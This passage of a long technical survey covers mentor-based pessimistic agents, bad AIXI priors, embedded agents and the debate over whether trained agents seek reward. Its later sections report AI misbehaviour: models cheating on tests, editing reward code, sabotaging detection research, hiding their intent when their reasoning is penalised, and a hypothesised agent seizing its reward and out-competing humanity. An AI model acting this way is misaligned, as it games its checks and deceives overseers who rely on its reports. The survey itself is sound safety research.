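If nobody knows which goals training will produce, one precaution is to keep an agent from doing things that nobody has tried. But an agent that never tries anything new learns little. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that AIXI can stop exploring too early because its current strategy seems good enough. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that an agent that explores enough to find the best behavior in every computable environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

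A mentor can do the risky exploring instead. The mentor is a person or trusted program that chooses the agent's actions whenever the agent hands over control. For two agents of this kind, researchers have proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its mentor and is very unlikely to be the first to cause a catastrophe.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a prior over many hypotheses about its environment, as AIXI does, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

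1. It keeps the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent.
2. It judges each plan by the kept hypothesis under which that plan does worst, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case value.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true.
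4. If the mentor would beat the agent's plan by more than a random margin, or if the plan's worst-case value is 0, the mentor chooses the action.

Suppose the hospital robot earns an average of 0.8 per step in a corridor it knows, and has never used the service elevator. It has two hypotheses. The first, with 90 percent probability, is that the elevator is a shortcut that would raise its average to 1. The second is identical until the robot enters the elevator, which then gets stuck, so the robot earns 0 forever. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the elevator at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and takes it. With β at 95 percent, the pessimistic robot has to keep both hypotheses. The elevator's worst-case value is 0, so the robot stays in the corridor.

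The robot can still learn about the elevator from its mentor. Suppose it thinks the mentor is 50 percent likely to take the elevator, and the random margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The robot defers only if it draws the favorable hypothesis (90 percent), a mentor who takes the elevator (50 percent) and a margin below 0.2 (10 percent), so it defers at 4.5 percent of steps. If the mentor then rides the elevator safely, the robot can rule out the second hypothesis and use the elevator itself. If the mentor keeps choosing the corridor, the robot learns that the mentor avoids the elevator, and it defers less often.

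Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They give no rate for either result.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Their safety theorem covers any event E that a program can detect, within certain limits on time and memory, from the record of what the agent has done and observed. The probability that the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time is at least

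1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment's "twin", a hypothesis that behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. In the elevator example, the second hypothesis is the twin of the first.

In the proof, if the twin is among the hypotheses the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either prefers another action or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, lets the mentor decide.

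The other step shows that the agent keeps the twin. Until E happens, the twin and the truth make the same predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. Misleading observations may lower the truth's probability, and they then lower the twin's in proportion. But the chance that the truth's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1 percent. So if the twin starts at one in a million, it stays above one in 100 million in at least 99 percent of runs, and an agent with β at 99.999999 percent will keep it.

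This guarantee is unusually broad because the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But it covers only the action that completes E. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer will eventually become 99 percent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin.

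If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become so certain. But by the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually make it. A catastrophe could happen the same way if the agent's earlier actions leave the mentor in a situation where an ordinary action is disastrous. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a mentor inherits the results of others' actions, and that more research is needed on whether mentors can stay safe under those conditions.

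### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from a simpler rule. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its hypotheses allow for a very bad reward, −L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose.

A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. This happens with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the mentor then stays in control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

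The table compares the agents in the elevator example. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, getting stuck means a reward of −L forever. The last column shows what happens if the corridor is blocked and the elevator is the only route.

| Agent | Value of the corridor | Value of the elevator | Choice | If the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 0.8 | 0.9 | Elevator | Takes the elevator |
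| Pessimistic, β = 85 percent | 0.8 | 1 | Elevator | Takes the elevator |
| Pessimistic, β = 95 percent | 0.8 | 0 | Corridor | Defers to the mentor |
| Golden Handcuffs, L = 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Corridor | Takes the elevator |
| Golden Handcuffs, L = 20 | 0.8 | −1.1 | Corridor | Defers to the mentor |

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the record from the beginning and halts at that moment. A short program can halt the first time the robot enters the elevator. A program that halts the 500th time must also contain the number 500, so it is longer. The universal prior gives noticeable weight to the hypothesis that when a short program of this kind halts, the reward becomes −L forever.

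Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event, and C a constant that depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows a small chance of failure. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors must cause the event at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can.

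But every additional bit in the event's description doubles the required L. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an L of about a million, even if C is zero. A program that could recognize an injured patient in camera images would be far longer than 20 bits.

### How fast the agent catches up

The Golden Handcuffs agent also has a bound on its regret, the reward it loses by not acting as well as the best mentor would. The number of steps among the first T at which it falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that would be about 10,000 of the first million steps.

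The constants are enormous, however. Suppose L is 20, γ is 0.99, there is one mentor, and the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−100). The bound then guarantees nothing until about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ steps have passed, or about 80 million years at one step per second. If L is a million instead, it takes about 2 × 10⁴³ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

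The mentors also keep taking over for a long time. With γ at 0.99, random takeovers alone put a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, 26 percent around the billionth and 4 percent around the trillionth. Takeovers for safety have a bounded expected total, at most about 140,000 steps when L is 20.

### What the proofs require

The guarantees for both agents assume exact Bayesian inference over a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. The prior also has to give enough weight to unlikely disasters. If a pessimistic robot with β at 95 percent thought the elevator had only a 1 percent chance of getting stuck, it would ignore that possibility and get in.

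Cohen and Hutter's proof works for any set of hypotheses in which the true environment has a twin for each event of concern, so the set doesn't have to include every computable hypothesis. An engineer with 1,000 hypotheses and a list of 20 dangerous events could add 20,000 twins, one for each hypothesis and event, and have a small agent that satisfies the theorem. But that agent would be safe only with respect to the listed events, and the theorem's main attraction is that nobody has to list them. Cohen and Hutter instead consider all hypotheses that a program can compute within a time limit. An algorithm can then approximate the agent, but Ebtekar and Cohen describe it as still very slow.

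The mentor has to avoid disasters but doesn't have to recognize them. A nurse who never takes the robot near the MRI scanner is a good mentor even if she doesn't know what the magnet would do to it. An overseer who has to block dangerous actions has a harder job, because they have to recognize which actions are dangerous.

The mentors' habits also limit what the agent can achieve. Because the Golden Handcuffs agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, it may never reach a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about their own agent. They argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic version could exploit any pattern that is more than 99 percent likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns.

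### How a bad prior ruins AIXI

AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on the programming language used to define its prior, even though changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. It gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after any other action.

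Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary universal mixture. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If AIXI expects the policy to earn more than 0.1 per step, it never departs and so never learns that the threat is empty. In one example, AIXI predicts bits and gets only a third right, while tossing a coin would get half right. The change of language that causes this failure is small by the usual measure, since any program in the original language needs at most 4 extra bits in the new one.

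The same mechanism protects the agents with mentors, which also avoid untested actions because these lead to disaster under some hypothesis. But their mentors keep exploring, so the agents eventually do about as well as a mentor under any prior that gives the truth some weight, though a bad prior makes this take longer.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI itself succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect it.

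"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that no objective sense remains in which AIXI is optimal, because every standard of optimality it considers is trivial, is one that AIXI fails, or depends on the programming language used to define the universal prior. A safety theorem about AIXI therefore has to hold for every universal prior or specify which priors it covers.

### AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

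AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes several predictors of this kind as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer but can never determine how close they are. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Tom Sterkenburg found in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Guarantees for computable agents therefore have to be proved separately.

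Hutter proved a performance guarantee for AIXItl, an agent he described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. AIXItl considers every program of at most l bits that runs for at most time t per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, but only uses programs for which it has found a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate. It therefore performs at least as well as any program that passes this test.

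AIXItl's computation time per step is proportional to 2^l × t. With l at 100 bits (about 13 characters of text) and t at one second, a single step would take about 4 × 10²² years. The guarantee also covers only reward, so it gives no reason to expect AIXItl to avoid unprecedented events.

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the uncomputable parts of AIXI with the two methods it is named after. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and spends more time on the promising ones. It predicts with context tree weighting, which assumes that the next bit depends only on a limited number of recent bits.

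Under that assumption, the method is exact. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. With at most five recent bits, there are 458,330 such trees, and the algorithm averages over all of them without going through them one by one.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) tested its agent on tasks including small mazes, tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only part of the board. In Pac-Man, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could.

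These results show that AIXI's design can work on a small scale, but they don't test the mentor theorems. The agent's limited memory would also be a problem for those theorems. Suppose a patient is allowed only two doses of a drug per day, and the robot is about to deliver a third. If the first delivery is too far back for any of the trees to include, none of them can represent the hypothesis that a third dose leads to disaster.

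### Networks that imitate universal prediction

A neural network can represent a much wider range of patterns, but it doesn't carry out exact Bayesian inference. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the output of random programs. Such a network would converge to Solomonoff induction if it had unlimited data, could represent any predictor, and was trained by a method that always found the best one.

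The researchers wrote their own seven-instruction programming language for this. They ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps and trained the networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. They also trained networks on two other kinds of data. One was a type of random sequence for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor, and the largest transformer (the type of network used in language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that carries a fixed-size memory from one symbol to the next) predicted these sequences about as well as context tree weighting.

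That is good evidence that training can produce nearly exact Bayesian prediction. But the transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, while the LSTMs still did fairly well. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how the transformers represented positions, since their training included no positions beyond 256. A different design might fix the problem. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee their networks are universal.

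The mentor theorems depend on very improbable hypotheses, so predicting typical sequences well is also not enough for them to hold. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is one in a million, and a network estimates it as one in a trillion. This error raises the network's average loss on the usual training measure by only about 0.00002 bits per prediction, so training would do little to correct it. Yet a Golden Handcuffs agent that used this network would go ahead when it should have deferred. A network can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction very well by the measure used in training without preserving the property that makes the agent safe.

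### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and can't try anything new. Ordinary Q-learning does badly here because it tends to overestimate values, especially those of actions that are rare in the log. Many offline methods therefore lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

A simple version subtracts 1/√n from an estimate based on n examples. If the log has 1,000 trips through the corridor with an average reward of 0.8, the corridor's value drops to 0.77. If it has two trips by elevator with an average reward of 1, the elevator's value drops to 0.29, and the robot takes the corridor. A neural network rarely receives the same input twice, so counting examples this way doesn't work. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead trains the network to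 give lower values to actions that are uncommon in the log.

Another approach is to train several models and use the most pessimistic one's estimate. Thomas Coste and colleagues, whom Ebtekar and Cohen cite, did this with models that predict rewards. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If five networks value the elevator at between 0.9 and 1, an agent that uses the lowest estimate still prefers it to the corridor. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, by contrast, the set of hypotheses is certain to include one in which the elevator is a disaster.

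Pessimism can also be excessive. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that a version of Q-learning that always assumes the worst did more harm than good. These practical methods use the same idea as the mentor theorems, but they have no comparable guarantee about unprecedented events, and most have no mentor to defer to when every option looks bad.

### Agents that are part of their environment

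Some researchers doubt that AIXI is a good model of any real agent, even one with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats its actions as entering the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game. Critics have argued that a robot based on AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer it runs on, because it doesn't understand that this would end its own calculations. Nate Soares objected that AIXI couldn't bargain sensibly with someone who can read its code.

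Cole Wyeth at first defended AIXI against nearly all such criticisms. He argued that small changes to AIXI would probably be enough, that people managed for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from the physical world, and that training language models doesn't address the problem either. He also thought that others can almost never read an agent's code. That seems wrong for AI systems, since developers routinely run copies of a model to see what it will do. Wyeth later called his original defense a drastic overstatement, and he now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not precise enough.

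Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. In the simplest environment they consider, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and the agent might never choose them, so it is unclear whether it would fail in practice.

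They also found that a small technical change can remove the problem. The universal prior's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it learns this environment and every other deterministic one, whatever actions it takes. This detail would be easy to overlook when building an approximation, which is a good reason to prove results again for each version of an agent.

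Wyeth and Hutter prefer another repair, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, so an agent like AIXI can be one of its own hypotheses. Realizability then holds even when the environment contains other such agents. The repaired agent still needs unlimited computation, and it isn't clear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

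Including an agent in its own model can also change how the agent acts. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. An agent that sees its choice as separate from the world defects, but one that predicts its own actions along with everything else can cooperate, because it treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will do. They consider the second kind of agent a better model of current systems based on language models, which also predict actions and observations together. If so, a theorem about how AIXI treats other agents may not hold for those systems, even where AIXI's predictions are accurate.

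The most serious problem of this kind for the Golden Handcuffs agent is that it might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out if a short program can detect the event and no mentor ever causes it. But a coding agent's mentors routinely write and run programs, and a program that can distinguish a successor from an ordinary program may have to be very long.

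## Interference with the reward signal, predicted and observed

Most of the proofs so far assume that an agent can't touch the equipment that produces its reward, but a real agent may be able to. If nurses rate the hospital robot's deliveries on a tablet, the robot could tap the top rating itself. Two theoretical arguments predict that a sufficiently capable agent would do something like this. Language models have since done things that look similar, so these predictions of danger can be compared with what trained networks do.

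### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent like AIXI a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite anything the agent is about to observe. The agent programs the box as part of each action. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan the same way but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
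|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its reward permanently to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Has the box produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Has the box produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Avoids constant use, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

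The reinforcement learner may try to use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if it has one. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P per step. Honest work has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Trying to use the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). The agent will try it by the time it is 67 percent sure of having a box if r is 0.5, or 91 percent sure if r is 0.9.

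Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best policy for a reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The box already guarantees full reward, so the learner only has to survive to collect it.

Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited computing power and are built to pursue reward, which is part of the formula that picks their actions. Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

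In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard defends his proposal to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has simpler problems. It may harm itself by mistake, like a person who takes a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to specify, in terms of the model, a goal like running a hospital well.

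### The number on the box and the number in the camera

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would find its own way to control its reward, even if nobody gave it a delusion box. In an article for The Conversation summarizing the argument, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is always right, so the designers are measuring the right thing.

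The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data fit both hypotheses equally well. If the agent starts out 90 percent sure of the first, it will still be 90 percent sure after a million steps.

The agent can settle the question by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The agent gets a reward of 1, which rules out the first hypothesis. It then has a reason to control what the camera sees.

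The value of the test depends on the agent's prior and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the agent gives up one step's reward of 0.6 to run the test, and controlling the camera would raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 per step. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10 percent chance and has a million steps left, the expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 40,000. With only five steps left, one of which it spends on the test, the expected gain is 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 it gives up. The test isn't worthwhile with a million steps left either if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, since the expected gain is then 0.0004.

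Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera in training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen considers this idea in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent could conclude that the camera's number counts unless someone presses the button. But he thinks enough complications of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too implausible for the agent to test, and he would like to see research on this.

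According to the last part of the argument, this would be dangerous because an agent that wants the camera to show a 1 forever can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, equipment failures and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and win. Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion.

| Assumption | What it is mainly about | Where it might fail |
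|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | The agent | A narrow system that never has to work out its task |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | The agent | The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed |
| Its prior doesn't strongly favor the box over the camera | The agent and its task | A chess program |
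| Testing the difference costs little | The world and the agent's planning horizon | A myopic agent |
| Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward | The world | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| A much more capable agent beats less capable ones if winning is possible | A contest between the agent and everyone else | Other AI systems might protect people, though Cohen expects them to accept a share of the reward instead |

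The first two assumptions describe an ideal reasoner, and a network trained for a finite time may not meet them. Whether the third holds depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that records its wins. An agent that operates computers has to understand files, programs and sensors anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from one of them adds little complexity. The fifth assumption is the hardest to check because it concerns what an agent more capable than any existing one could do.

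### Whether training produces agents that want reward

Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, objected to the premise that trained agents pursue reward. His 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, considered policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which reward only sets how strongly training reinforces what the network just did. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it.

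Suppose the bin gives a reward of 1 and a button on the trainer's desk gives a reward of 10. AIXI could work out from its model of the world that the button gives more reward, and press it without having pressed it before. A robot trained with REINFORCE learns only from what it has tried. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button in each episode and trains for a million episodes, there is a 99.9 percent chance that it never presses the button, in which case training never reinforces pressing it.

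The convergence theorem for Q-learning guarantees that a learner will come to value the reward button correctly only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. He adds that a trash-collecting robot that understood the button might avoid it, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

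Experiments on goal misgeneralization support part of this. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network competently pursues a goal that matched the reward in training but doesn't match it elsewhere. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is one example. In another experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Both agents had learned goals that correlated with reward in training, rather than the goal of getting reward.

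Cohen regards this as a failure to consider other hypotheses, and expects it to limit how capable an agent can become. When the keys stop being useful, a better agent would notice and change its behavior. He also points out that agents in some of these experiments may have had no chance to do so, because they no longer received rewards during the test.

Cohen's main reply to Turner concerns agents that have to learn new tasks. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must find out what counts as success in each one. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to maximize reward.

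Turner had already answered the second point with an analogy. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it, such as picking up trash. Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow optimizer that works only through real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where a stand-in for reward stops working.

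Cohen and Turner disagree mainly about whether AIXI resembles anything people will build. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doesn't think training makes systems more like AIXI as they improve. He suspects the important factor is how much an agent's behavior depends on searching through possible plans as it acts. Cohen's argument seems stronger for agents that plan with a learned model and keep learning from reward, while Turner's seems stronger for networks that repeat what training reinforced.

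Language models fall in between. Developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods, but the models can reason about a plan before acting. They have also learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, which Turner says he hadn't taken into account in 2022. Training could therefore reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. In his 2025 follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unless developers ask for it.

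*Two notions of a goal*, a later post that discusses Turner's essay, distinguishes deployed agents whose training has ended from those that keep learning. Once training has ended, an agent still chooses actions, but rewards no longer change how it chooses. It may have no reward signal left to seize, though it could still pursue something that resembled reward in training, such as a passing test result.

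### Exploiting a test and altering the reward

People use the term "reward hacking" both for agents that exploit a badly designed reward and for agents that alter the reward signal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it in the first sense, as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true reward until true performance gets worse. A coding model does this if it leaves the tests unchanged but writes a program that contains the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Altering the signal is usually called reward tampering or wireheading, and *Against Proxy*, a 2026 philosophy paper, also treats it separately.

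Better tests can prevent the first kind, which is also called "specification gaming". Cohen dislikes that term because it suggests that designers only have to specify the reward more carefully. His argument is about the second kind, which could occur even if the box's number were perfect.

Leike and colleagues tested both in their gridworlds. In a boat race, the agent earned 3 points whenever it entered certain tiles in a clockwise direction. It could earn as much by moving back and forth over one of these tiles as by completing laps. In a garden, the agent earned a reward for each tomato plant that looked watered, and the plants dried out at random. One tile held a bucket that acted as a simple delusion box. When the agent stepped onto that tile, the bucket covered its head and every plant looked watered.

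Rainbow and A2C, the two learners from the off-switch experiment, learned to cheat in both environments. In the garden, they did what Ring and Orseau had predicted for a reinforcement learner, although they were small networks with no explicit plan for controlling their reward. But a learner that moves at random on such a small grid will soon step on the bucket, and training will then reinforce going there. Turner also expects an agent to keep pressing a reward button that it happened to press early in training. The garden result confirms the predicted behavior, but we can't tell from it whether an agent wants reward or has learned to walk to a particular tile.

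Some cases are hard to classify. One reader of Turner's follow-up mentioned a model that was asked to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer so that it always showed zero. The reader thought this looked like reward tampering. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, supplies an input to the reward calculation and isn't part of it, which would make the change an exploit by Turner's definition. But Cohen expects an agent to tamper with the camera, so the model interfered where he expects interference, whatever its reason.

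### Cheating and tampering by language models

In an early experiment on tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehavior. The tasks progressed from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a task they hadn't trained it on, in which it could edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

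The model rarely tampered with its reward. Turner reports 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, while Denison and colleagues reported 45 in 32,768. Both rates are below 0.2 percent, and Turner cites the result as evidence that models don't seek reward for its own sake. An ideal reward-maximizer that saw an easy way to raise its reward would have used it nearly every time. However, a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the milder misbehavior never tampered in 100,000 trials, so that training had some effect.

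The robot with the button was safe only because it almost never tried the button, but even a rare behavior can matter if training continues. In a million episodes, a model would tamper about 1,400 times at Denison and colleagues' rate of one in 728, and about 240 times at Turner's rate. A policy-gradient method could reinforce each instance.

Exploiting tests is much more common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7 percent. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of solution followed the user's intentions, it consistently answered no, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the request.

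The scores that o3 inflated were not rewards, because METR was testing the model rather than training it. A reader of Turner's follow-up describes models like o3 as wanting to "solve the task", in a sense closer to passing the tests than to doing what the user meant. The reader doubts that o3 would interfere with its own reward circuit if it could. But an AI that strongly wants to pass its tests might become dangerous for much the same reasons as one that wants reward.

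*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, bears more directly on Turner's argument. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations. When the researchers asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials.

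The researchers repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in nearly all cases, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The two models received much the same rewards for much the same actions, yet they learned different things. This is hard to explain if reward alone determines an agent's goals, but it fits Turner's view that training reinforces whatever thinking led to the action. That thinking might be "I am breaking the rules" in the first model and "I am doing what they asked" in the second.

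Developers can't easily tell what a model is aiming for by reading its written reasoning. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a high reward might be seeking reward for its own sake, seeking it for some other purpose, or just referring to doing the task well. Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), where a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to hide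 its intent and kept cheating.

Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. It is hard to draw conclusions from a model's good behavior in a test it might have recognized.

### A similar outcome from a different cause

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument doesn't predict the cheating seen so far. Cohen expects a rational reward-maximizer to avoid any interference that people would notice and stop, because it would lose all its future reward if it were switched off. When his interviewers asked whether somewhat less advanced agents would cause similar problems on a smaller scale, he doubted that the argument applied to them. So a model that openly edits a timer is not an early version of the agent he describes. For the same reason, the rarity of reward tampering in current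 models is little evidence against the argument.

Turner's account fits the observations better. Models often exploit tests, a behavior that training can easily reinforce. They seldom alter the reward calculation, which they have rarely had a chance to do in training. What they learn also depends on the instructions that accompany the reward. The outcome resembles the one the idealized arguments predict, since the agent gets a high score without doing what people wanted, but the cause appears to differ.

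A more recent theoretical result is closer to what models do because it concerns the exploitation of flawed objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score on a fixed objective. The objective depends only on outcomes and is an imperfect version of what the designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what they want. An agent that acts at random, such as a humanoid robot that falls over because its network is untrained, is safe because it isn't competent enough to do much harm.

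No one in this model tampers with a reward signal, so better protection for the signal wouldn't help. Limiting the agent's capabilities would help, and limiting them by the right amount even makes the outcome valuable. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that today's methods of AI development produce. But their agent maximizes that objective perfectly, and a trained network may have learned to pursue something else, so Turner's objection applies to their theorem too.

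Turner has proposed a test that could show he is wrong. Researchers would give a trained model clear choices between raising its reward without doing the task and doing the task without raising its reward. He would count the model as a reward-seeker if it chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal. The result would count only if nobody had told the model to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. A stricter version would use a model trained on no text about AI, since a model might seek reward only because its training data described AI systems doing so.

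## Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

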